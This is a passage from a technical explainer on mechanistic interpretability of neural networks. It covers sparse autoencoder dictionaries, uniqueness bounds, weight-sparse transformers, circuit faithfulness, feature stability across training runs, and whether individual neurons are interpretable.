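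The test closest to the name-swapping experiment is RAVEL, which measures whether an intervention can change one attribute of something, such as a city, without affecting its other attributes. OrtSAE did no better on it than the other two dictionaries. This is a reason to doubt that orthogonal directions are enough to isolate an intervention when the model itself has not changed.

Reducing overlap also has only a limited effect on whether a sparse description is unique. Miller and colleagues restate a theorem that guarantees a unique description with K directions if

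K < ½(1 + 1/coherence)

The largest overlap in the dictionary must be below 0.0256 to guarantee that a description with 20 features is unique. That is only slightly above the Welch floor of 0.0205. The same number of random directions in the same dimension have a largest overlap of about 0.13, which guarantees uniqueness only for descriptions with up to four features. Descriptions with more features may still be unique.

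### Describing a network or changing it

Whether an overlap penalty improves a dictionary depends on where the overlap came from. If the dictionary's entry for "elephant" is an equal mixture of two orthogonal features, "elephant" and "starts with E", it has an overlap of 0.71 with the entry for "starts with E". Pushing the two entries apart makes the dictionary describe the network more accurately.

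But suppose the network itself represents "French" and "legal text" along directions 80 degrees apart. A penalty could make the dictionary's directions orthogonal by turning the one for legal text 10 degrees away from French. The dictionary would then represent an English contract as 0.17 French and 0.98 legal text. The later layers would still receive the same activation vector, with the same crosstalk, but the dictionary would represent that crosstalk as a small amount of French. Removing the dictionary's legal text component from the activation would leave the French component behind.

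The pressure to use few features discourages this kind of distortion, because the contract now needs two entries instead of one. A small loss of accuracy still doesn't rule out the distortion. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does not require all the directions in its dictionary to be orthogonal. Its autoencoder uses matching pursuit, the one-feature-at-a-time procedure described earlier, so each new feature has to explain something that the previous one did not.

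Miller and colleagues, by contrast, changed the network. After fine-tuning, their dictionary is part of the model, and the later layers cannot use anything it leaves out, so it describes the new model more reliably at that layer. The result is not evidence that the original Gemma had nearly orthogonal features, or that the same swaps would work there. That limitation matters for explaining a model already in use, though it may not matter to someone who wants a model that is easier to control.

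Some methods fall between the two. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a trained weight matrix as the product of two matrices that contain mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each coordinate between A and B reads from a few entries of the activation vector and writes to a few others, so researchers can remove it separately. Replacing one matrix does not require training a new network. But approximation errors could accumulate when Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, so they fine-tuned the nonzero values. They also scored each circuit (a set of parts that together perform a task) against the replacement model instead of the original.

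A replacement that gives the right outputs may still calculate them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this for cross-layer transcoders, which are widely used to trace how features produce an output. In a toy model whose true calculation is known, the transcoders could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of single-step ones that produced the same behavior.

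### Transformers with mostly zero weights

A more drastic approach is to train the network with most of its weights set to zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with small transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

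In an ordinary network, a neuron reads from the whole activation vector, so nearly every feature can leak into it. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights cannot pick up anything stored in entries it does not read from. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says the main advantage of the method is that there are no interference weights between features if we treat individual neurons and entries as the features. That condition is only partly met, since Gao and colleagues report that concepts are often still spread over several neurons or entries that are also used for other things.

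The models were tested on 20 simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. At the same performance, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a comparable dense model.

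The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections, so most of these serve other purposes.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text to measure how deeply the list is nested. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average, and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. The model made mistakes in both cases. The full model, with no parts removed, also made mistakes on the long lists, which is good evidence that the circuit describes what the model does.

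The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and its circuits smaller, but they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

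They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two models to translate between their activations, changed one entry in the sparse model's activations, and applied the translated change to the dense model. Changing the entry for quotation mark type made the dense model much more likely to choose a single quote, and a similar test on another task partly worked. These results are preliminary, but the method offers a way to study a dense model without replacing it.

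### How much of a sparse model is readable

The 20 tasks cover only a small part of what the models do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled individual nonzero weights and asked when each one matters. They removed a weight, collected the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those tokens. A rule passed only if, on new text, restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent.

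About 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model reliably passed, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. In the fairest comparison, between two models with the same architecture that were both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6 percent for the sparse model and 1.5 percent for the dense one.

Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that passes the test. Some of these weights have effects too small for the test to measure reliably. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed.

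### Small circuits that can mislead

Circuits that are easy to read may still misrepresent the full model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then checked whether those circuits work the same way as the models they came from.

One check used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. There is no reason to expect that the model learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95 percent accurate. The ordinary task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 parts. Part of a circuit found for a real task may therefore also come from the search rather than from the model.

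Some parts had different roles in the circuit and the full model. For example, one responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full model. An attention head attended specifically to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the circuit. The circuit still worked because the parts it kept responded strongly only to names.

Drori also tested whether circuits generalize like the full model. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first person. During the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required accuracy. Many of the resulting circuits used only this shortcut and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave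 the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases, so it was not relying on the shortcut alone.

Removing most of a network changes the inputs to everything that remains, which gives the search many ways to produce the right answer. According to a comment on Drori's post, the search can delete important parts whose effects cancel each other. The final normalization can also help, because it scales up whatever is left, as it does in self-repair. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalized better in one model but worse in another.

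Drori set the removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with average values. Drori found that zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but suspects that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have taken about 100 parts for the simple pronoun task. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training. The comment suggests removing many random or deliberately difficult combinations of the supposedly irrelevant parts, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient set of deletions.

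## Whether two dictionaries agree on the features

Studies that delete a dictionary entry or change its strength usually treat the entry as part of the network. If it is, a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same activations should learn it too. Researchers have tested this by training dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights or only in their size. These dictionaries share some features, and how many they share depends on the type of SAE.

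### When the sparse description is unique

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can describe the same vector in many ways, but a sparse description may still be unique. The theorem that Miller and colleagues restate guarantees this for descriptions with up to K features if

K < ½(1 + 1/coherence)

The proof is short. Suppose a vector has two different descriptions, each with at most K directions. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2K directions that equals zero. Let c be the largest weight in this sum, ignoring signs. The other directions, at most 2K − 1 of them, have to cancel the direction with that weight. Each has a weight of at most c, and its overlap with that direction is at most the coherence, so

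c ≤ (2K − 1) × coherence × c

This is impossible when K is below the limit.

At a coherence of 0.0205, the Welch floor for the Gemma dictionary, the limit is 24.9, so descriptions with up to 24 features are unique. At a coherence of 0.5, the limit is 1.5, so only descriptions with one feature are sure to be unique. Three directions 120 degrees apart have this coherence, and descriptions that use two of them need not be unique, because the values (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same vector.

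Most SAEs do not allow negative values, which rules out the second description. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Engineers use it anyway because coherence is easy to calculate. *Identification-While-Scanning of a Multi-Aircraft Formation Based on Sparse Recovery for Narrowband Radar*, for example, applies it to the number of aircraft a radar can distinguish in a formation, and notes that a more accurate test is too hard to compute.

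Ordinary dictionaries are far from meeting the condition. In the standard dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues measured, neighboring directions overlapped so much that the theorem guarantees uniqueness only when at most one feature is active, but the dictionary used about 70 at a time.

The theorem also assumes that the directions are known, but an SAE has to learn them. Shi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well. There are proofs that some methods find the true directions, but they rely on assumptions about the data that nobody has verified for a language model.

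### Training the same dictionary twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 entries. They paired the entries one-to-one across the two dictionaries, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case.

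The two dictionaries shared only 42 percent of their entries. For dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Adding more runs slowly increased the share of entries with a match. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the entries in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some unmatched entries look sensible. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A researcher with only the other dictionary would probably have missed it. On average, though, entries that recurred in more runs were easier to describe.

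These percentages depend partly on how the dictionaries are built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features, and more agreement after longer training. An older type of SAE, which penalizes the sum of the values instead of keeping only the k largest, was also more consistent. In a control that Shi and colleagues describe, 94 percent of a dictionary's 3,072 entries had a close match in a second run, but this test was looser because it compared only writing directions.

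In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked which entries recur across runs and whether the others matter. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and 64 active at a time. About 52 percent of the entries were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95 percent of the other runs. About 10 percent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 percent. The unstable share fell with more training, then leveled off at around 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

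The unstable entries mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words. They were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many of them as of the stable entries. Deleting them still harmed the model's predictions much less than deleting the stable ones. The entries that differ most between runs therefore have little effect individually.

Unstable entries also lay in a smaller part of the activation space, which was roughly the same in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. The other 80 were recovered in nearly every run, but those in the plane were recovered only about a quarter of the time. With so many directions in two dimensions, each run can cover the plane with a different set, so two dictionaries can span the same plane without sharing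 any directions in it. The experiment shows that this crowding is enough to cause instability, but not that it explains all the unstable entries in GPT-2.

### Whether the same ablation carries over

Two entries can point in similar directions and still be active on different inputs, so deleting them may have different effects. Li (2026) measured those effects directly in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. The study uses two networks that process images, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size. For each combination, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in random seed, sampled 128 features from each, and matched every sampled feature with its partner in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs.

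For each pair, Li deleted the first feature from every token at the chosen layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output, Δ. Deleting the partner instead gave a second change, Δ′. The error is

sum of ‖Δ′ − Δ‖² ÷ sum of ‖Δ‖²

with both sums over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training. An ablation carries over if the error is at most 0.25, so that the difference between the two changes is no more than half as large as the first change.

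| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active at a time | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 20% | 52% | 79% |
| Pairs whose ablation carries over | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Features that carry over to all four other dictionaries | 8% | 33% | 58% |

The agreement is more than chance would produce. When Li shuffled the partners among the sampled features, none of 4,608 pairs passed, and no pair passed when the second SAE had random writing directions. But in the first setting, an ablation result from one dictionary would usually not have replicated in another.

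Similar directions were necessary but not sufficient. No pair with either cosine at 0.7 or below passed, and at layer 6 of DINOv2 about two fifths of the pairs above that cutoff failed too. A formula for the same error at the edited layer, before any later layer has run, helps explain why:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two writing directions, ρ measures how closely the two features' values agree across tokens, and r is the partner's strength relative to the first feature. The smallest error any r can give is 1 − (cρ)², so an error of 0.25 or less requires c to be at least 0.866. This means the two directions must be within 30 degrees of each other, while the common cutoff of 0.7 accepts directions 45 degrees apart. Applying the 0.25 limit at the edited layer correctly predicted the final outcome for all but 23 to 34 pairs in each setting, so the later layers rarely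 changed the outcome.

A feature without a good partner might be spread over several features in the other dictionary. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second dictionary's features to the original feature's contribution. The number of successful transfers rose only slightly, from 304 to 345 in the first setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the third. This is compatible with the shared planes that Gerasimov and colleagues found. Two dictionaries can cover the same space but divide up the inputs differently, in which case fixed weights cannot convert one division into the other.

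The settings with more active features had less agreement, as one would expect if sparser descriptions are closer to being unique. But the settings also differ in network, layer or dictionary size, so the comparison does not show that the number of active features caused the difference. Nobody has run the same test on a language model, where the percentages could be quite different.

### Entries that split into smaller ones

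A larger dictionary may also divide the same information differently. Leask and colleagues explain how this can produce combined entries such as "blue square". With three colors and three shapes, a dictionary of six entries needs two to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. Training favors the sparser description, even if the network treats color and shape separately.

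Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the writing directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 entries. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the entry for Albert Einstein from parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73 percent of the time.

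The parts explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so many entries contain something the parts do not capture. The experiment analyzed only the dictionary and did not test whether GPT-2 itself handles Einstein as a combination of these parts.

Larger dictionaries add new features as well as splitting those found in smaller ones. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 entries and found 657 entries in the larger one with no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

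Even a very large dictionary may not stop splitting features and settle on the network's own, because the training objective can reward splitting when the data has no further structure to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data contained exactly two clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary with 1,000 entries scored better than the best dictionary with two on the usual objective, which combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

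### How correlation distorts an entry

Suppose a network has two orthogonal features, "animal" and "dog". A quarter of texts mention an animal, and a fifth of those mention a dog. Each feature has a value of 1 when present, so a text about a cat has the activation vector "animal" and a text about a dog has "animal" + "dog". An accurate dictionary has one entry for each feature and uses both on dog texts.

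A sparser dictionary keeps the "animal" entry for cats but changes the other entry's direction to "animal" + "dog". It reconstructs every text perfectly and uses only one entry for a dog text, so the "animal" entry must be inactive on dogs. This is absorption, as with "elephant" and "starts with E". The sum of the values on a dog text falls from 2 to 1, or to 1.41 if every direction must have length one, so the sparsity penalty falls either way.

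Hedging happens when a dictionary has too few entries. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single entry on data with the probabilities above. The entry learned a mixture in which the "dog" part was about a quarter as large as the "animal" part, whereas ideally it would have represented only "animal".

A calculation for the simplest case gives nearly the same answer. If the entry reads and writes along one direction of length one and there is no bias, the best direction is 0.97 "animal" + 0.23 "dog". Its average squared error is 0.038, compared with 0.05 for a pure "animal" entry, because the slightly wrong direction recovers some of the dog information that the pure entry loses.

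The table shows what deleting a dictionary entry subtracts from the activation vector. The network and its features are the same in every row.

| Dictionary | Entry deleted | Removed from a cat text | Removed from a dog text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "animal" | 1 animal | 1 animal |
| Accurate | "dog" | nothing | 1 dog |
| With absorption | "animal" | 1 animal | nothing |
| With absorption | "dog" | nothing | 1 animal and 1 dog |
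| With hedging | its only entry | 0.95 animal and 0.22 dog | 1.17 animal and 0.28 dog |

With absorption, deleting the "animal" entry doesn't remove the "animal" feature from texts about dogs, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network can recognize dogs as animals without that feature. Deleting the "dog" entry removes both features, so any change could come from either one. With hedging, deleting the "animal" entry leaves a cat text with a "dog" value of −0.22, although the text never mentioned dogs. These side effects would look like crosstalk, even though the network's own features are orthogonal.

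Shi and colleagues describe a case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One entry responds to words beginning with S but not to "short", which activates a separate entry for that word. Deleting the "short" entry reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while deleting any other entry changed it by no more than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the first-letter direction from the "short" entry before deleting it.

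Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow and hedging gets worse as they shrink, so no size avoids both. To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new entries to trained dictionaries, continued training, and checked whether the old entries moved along the directions of the new ones. They moved this way more than chance would explain at every size from 128 to 65,536 entries, though much less in the largest. The nested Matryoshka design, which reduces absorption, makes hedging worse because its innermost part is effectively a very narrow dictionary.

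Hedging can occur whenever features are correlated, even negatively. When "dog" was less likely to occur with the other feature, the single entry learned a negative amount of it. A mixed entry can still be accurate, because the network itself may represent correlated features with overlapping directions.

### Whether there is one list to find

Paulo and Belrose note that people who hope to list all of a model's features, perhaps to check that none is dangerous, seem to assume that a unique, objective list exists. This assumption is explicit in the strong feature hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, everything a network represents has its own direction, each direction has one meaning a person can understand, and a complete catalog of directions would therefore explain the network.

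The many known examples of features as directions support the claim that networks represent some properties this way, but there are reasons to doubt that they represent all properties this way. Concepts have no natural smallest size. "Dog" could be one feature, a group of breeds, or a combination of traits, and a growing dictionary can keep dividing it until there is an entry for every example in the data. Some directions may also have no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a direction could track how many steps of a calculation are complete, but a list of the texts that activate it would make no sense to anyone who did not already understand the calculation.

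A network can also behave as if it had some knowledge without storing it in any one place. A chess program that searches millions of positions may choose one move over another because of the whole search, with no internal variable that holds the reason. If a goal or strategy arose this way in a language model, no feature would represent it, so its absence from a dictionary would not be evidence that the model lacked it.

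This argument counts mainly against conclusions that depend on having found every feature. It does not affect individual findings. If a direction detects French and deleting it changes how a model handles French, that result holds whether or not a complete list of features exists.

### Features that do not add up to the activation vector

The additive model may also fail, because the activation vector need not be the sum of all the features, even if every feature has a direction and a later layer can read each one accurately.

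Suppose a model stores 1,000 cities in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as population and temperature. One part of the model reads the direction for Paris to recall facts about Paris. Another reads the temperature direction to determine what clothes are suitable, and does the same for countries and rooms. If the cities are spread out evenly, the directions for any two typically overlap by about 0.14, so a threshold can identify a single city. The model can then read and use all 1,050 directions, 1,000 for cities and 50 for attributes.

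The vector for Paris can be written as 1 times the Paris direction or as a sum of 50 attribute directions. Adding the two together gives twice the vector, so a dictionary with all 1,050 directions must assign values that differ from the ones the model reads. A sparse dictionary would set Paris to 1 and every attribute to 0, although another part of the model reads a temperature of, say, 0.2. Deleting Paris would also remove its temperature. That change would look like crosstalk, but the temperature reading was correct and the model was using it.

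Paris can be described as a single feature or as a bundle of attributes, like the blue square, and neither description is best for the whole layer. One objection to the single feature is that the attributes are the real features, since the model could not represent a different city with all of Paris's attributes. But a circuit that stores facts about Paris reads one particular direction, and describing that circuit in terms of attributes takes 50 connections instead of one. Other circuits are simpler to describe in terms of attributes.

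Nobody knows how common such arrangements are in language models. If they are common, a better dictionary would not solve the problem. Researchers would have to start from the circuits in the weights and find which directions each one reads from and writes to, which is the aim of methods that split up a model's parameters.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. An incomplete dictionary can still be useful, so the fair test is how well it performs particular tasks.

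SAEs are usually not the best tool for detecting a concept someone has already named. Shi and colleagues review a comparison on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, in which several methods trained on labeled examples beat SAE entries. In another study, classifiers built on SAE values did worse on average than ordinary ones trained directly on the activations, even when labels were scarce or unreliable. Hedging and absorption may partly explain this, because hedging makes an entry respond to things it should ignore and absorption makes it miss cases it should catch.

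A stronger argument for dictionaries is that they can help researchers discover concepts, whereas labeling examples requires someone to have thought of the concept first. Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had entries for deception, bias and vulnerabilities in computer code. Shi and colleagues point out that the researchers hand-picked these examples, and that nobody has measured how much dictionaries help find concepts that were not specified in advance.

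Disagreement between runs can help to sort the candidate features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatically written descriptions of the entries could still score well, so the scores alone did not reveal the failure. Comparing runs did, because hardly any entries recurred from one run to the next.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the entries from many runs on the trained model, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable entries. A researcher can get a more repeatable set of features by training several dictionaries, which takes several times the compute, even if there is no single correct set.

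## Whether single neurons are a cleaner basis

Researchers have to train a dictionary, but every network already has a set of axes, its neurons. Most of a transformer's neurons are in its MLPs, the layers that alternate with attention. An MLP takes the residual stream as input, calculates one value for each neuron, and uses these values to compute what it adds back to the stream. The values form an activation vector in which each neuron is one axis.

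The neuron axes of a layer are exactly orthogonal, and there are as many of them as dimensions, so they are a basis in the strict mathematical sense. If each neuron represented one feature, the features inside that layer would have no crosstalk. Setting a neuron to zero would be the same as projecting out its direction, and it would not change any other neuron in the layer.

### Why the neuron axes are special

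A space has infinitely many sets of orthogonal axes, because rotating one set gives another. A purely linear layer could use any of them equally well, because the next weights could undo the rotation. But an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which singles out the neuron axes.

For example, if two neurons receive the values 1 and −1, a ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

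A feature with its own neuron has its own threshold, but when two features share a neuron, one can push the neuron's total input below zero and erase the other. This favors aligning features with neurons during training but does not guarantee it. The choice of activation function also matters. The post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a 2022 experiment in which changing the activation function substantially increased the share of neurons that people could interpret, with little or no loss in performance.

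Most researchers stopped using single neurons as their unit of analysis because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2023 study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Superposition could explain these mixed responses, and sparse autoencoders gave researchers a way to look for features without relying on single neurons.

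### The estimate of 90 percent

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed position. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons in modern language models are understandable. Its main estimate, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, is that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

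A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in Qwen models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, because each one multiplies two readings of the activation vector h:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It is close to zero when g·h is very negative and close to g·h when g·h is large and positive, so the first reading acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second reading determines the sign of the activation, a. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector, w, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one.

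A neuron could be positive on sports reports and negative on recipes, with a different effect in each case. Counting its positive and negative poles separately gives each pole one clear function. This is reasonable, since a neuron cannot have both signs on the same token. But two features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension are also the smallest example of superposition. If 90 percent of poles have one function, a layer can still hold almost twice as many features as neurons.

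The audits count small related uses as part of a pole's main function. Cammarata explains these uses by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

The 90 percent figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broadly the judge defines one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In many of the cases where it seemed to be doing an unrelated job, it was predicting that the next word was "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide and says it was included because early reviewers felt unanchored without a number.

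The essay also revisits InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable at first. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger versions had several for particular kinds of car. The toy model that produced the pentagon instead made unrelated features share dimensions when it had more features than dimensions, but its features were independent, so there was no broader category for it to represent instead.

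### Testing what neurons do

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that was overwhelmingly important for the output. Some had several, and the researchers accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

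Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Some of those weak activations may be crosstalk from the residual stream, in which case it has little effect on later layers.

Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what the neuron detects. In a harder test, the model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with these predictions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron.

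### One concept at a time

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap translated the output vectors into concepts with the Jacobian lens (J-lens) and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

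One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it did not mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w, and translating w itself would give the wrong description.

The 1 percent figure covers only neurons whose output mixes concepts, so some of the other 99 percent may still have more than one meaning across inputs. The John neuron responds to unrelated subjects and would fail a test that required a single topic, but it passes Shone and Dunlap's test because it adds the same name each time. A neuron that responded to cars and cats would fail their test only if its output also mixed the two, for example by promoting both "engine" and "whiskers" whenever it was active. A neuron can also add different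 concepts at different times through its two poles.

The difference matters for ablation. Deleting the John neuron removes some support for the answer "John" on a question about the Gospels. Deleting it permanently to make the model forget the password cracker would probably weaken the Gospel answer too. This side effect would occur even if no two feature directions overlapped.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria researchers use to judge whether a unit has one meaning, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. Cammarata's audits and Shone and Dunlap's test measure different things, so they support each other only loosely.

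The second test also depends on the J-lens, a single linear map for each layer. Anthropic calculates it by averaging, over many token positions, how later activity responds to small changes in the activation vector. Anthropic reports that noisy positions can corrupt this average. The lens could also miss a second concept that matters only in certain contexts.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

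Even if each neuron represents only one concept, a concept may need many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. Deleting one of them may have little effect, for the same reason as deleting a redundant dictionary entry. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that neurons in AlexNet, an older image model, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

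*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so describing a circuit with a learned dictionary does not necessarily take fewer parts than describing it with neurons.

Models still need many neurons to process each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, or about 4,600 per layer on average across the largest model's 62 layers.

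The sparsity that Tigges and colleagues reported also depends on what they counted. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, and they left untouched one MLP that handles every token. When inneratom-ai included that MLP, Tigges and colleagues' rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons, though only 12 percent were needed when all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted the tokens.

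### Whether the labels are too generous

If "one job" is defined loosely enough, almost any neuron could look clean. The link from "iy" to "do it yourself" is convincing because Cammarata could follow it through training. Without that history, a judge could invent a similar link between two things that share a neuron by accident. Gerasimov and colleagues got well-scoring descriptions even from an untrained network, so a good score does not by itself show that a neuron has learned one job.

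Outside reactions to the essay were divided. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because labeling a neuron requires much less than explaining how it works with all the others. In late November, inneratom-ai announced a labeling study to test the 90 percent estimate.

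### Overlap in the residual stream

Neurons are orthogonal only within their own layer. Their output vectors share the residual stream, which usually has too few dimensions for them all to be orthogonal. In Qwen3-8B, each of the 36 MLPs has 12,288 neurons, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogs the effects of pushing individual neurons. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so each layer writes along three times as many directions as the stream has dimensions.

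With every output vector scaled to length one, the floor derived for dictionaries applies here as well. An average neuron's squared overlaps with the others in its layer must add up to at least

(12,288 − 4,096)/4,096 = 2

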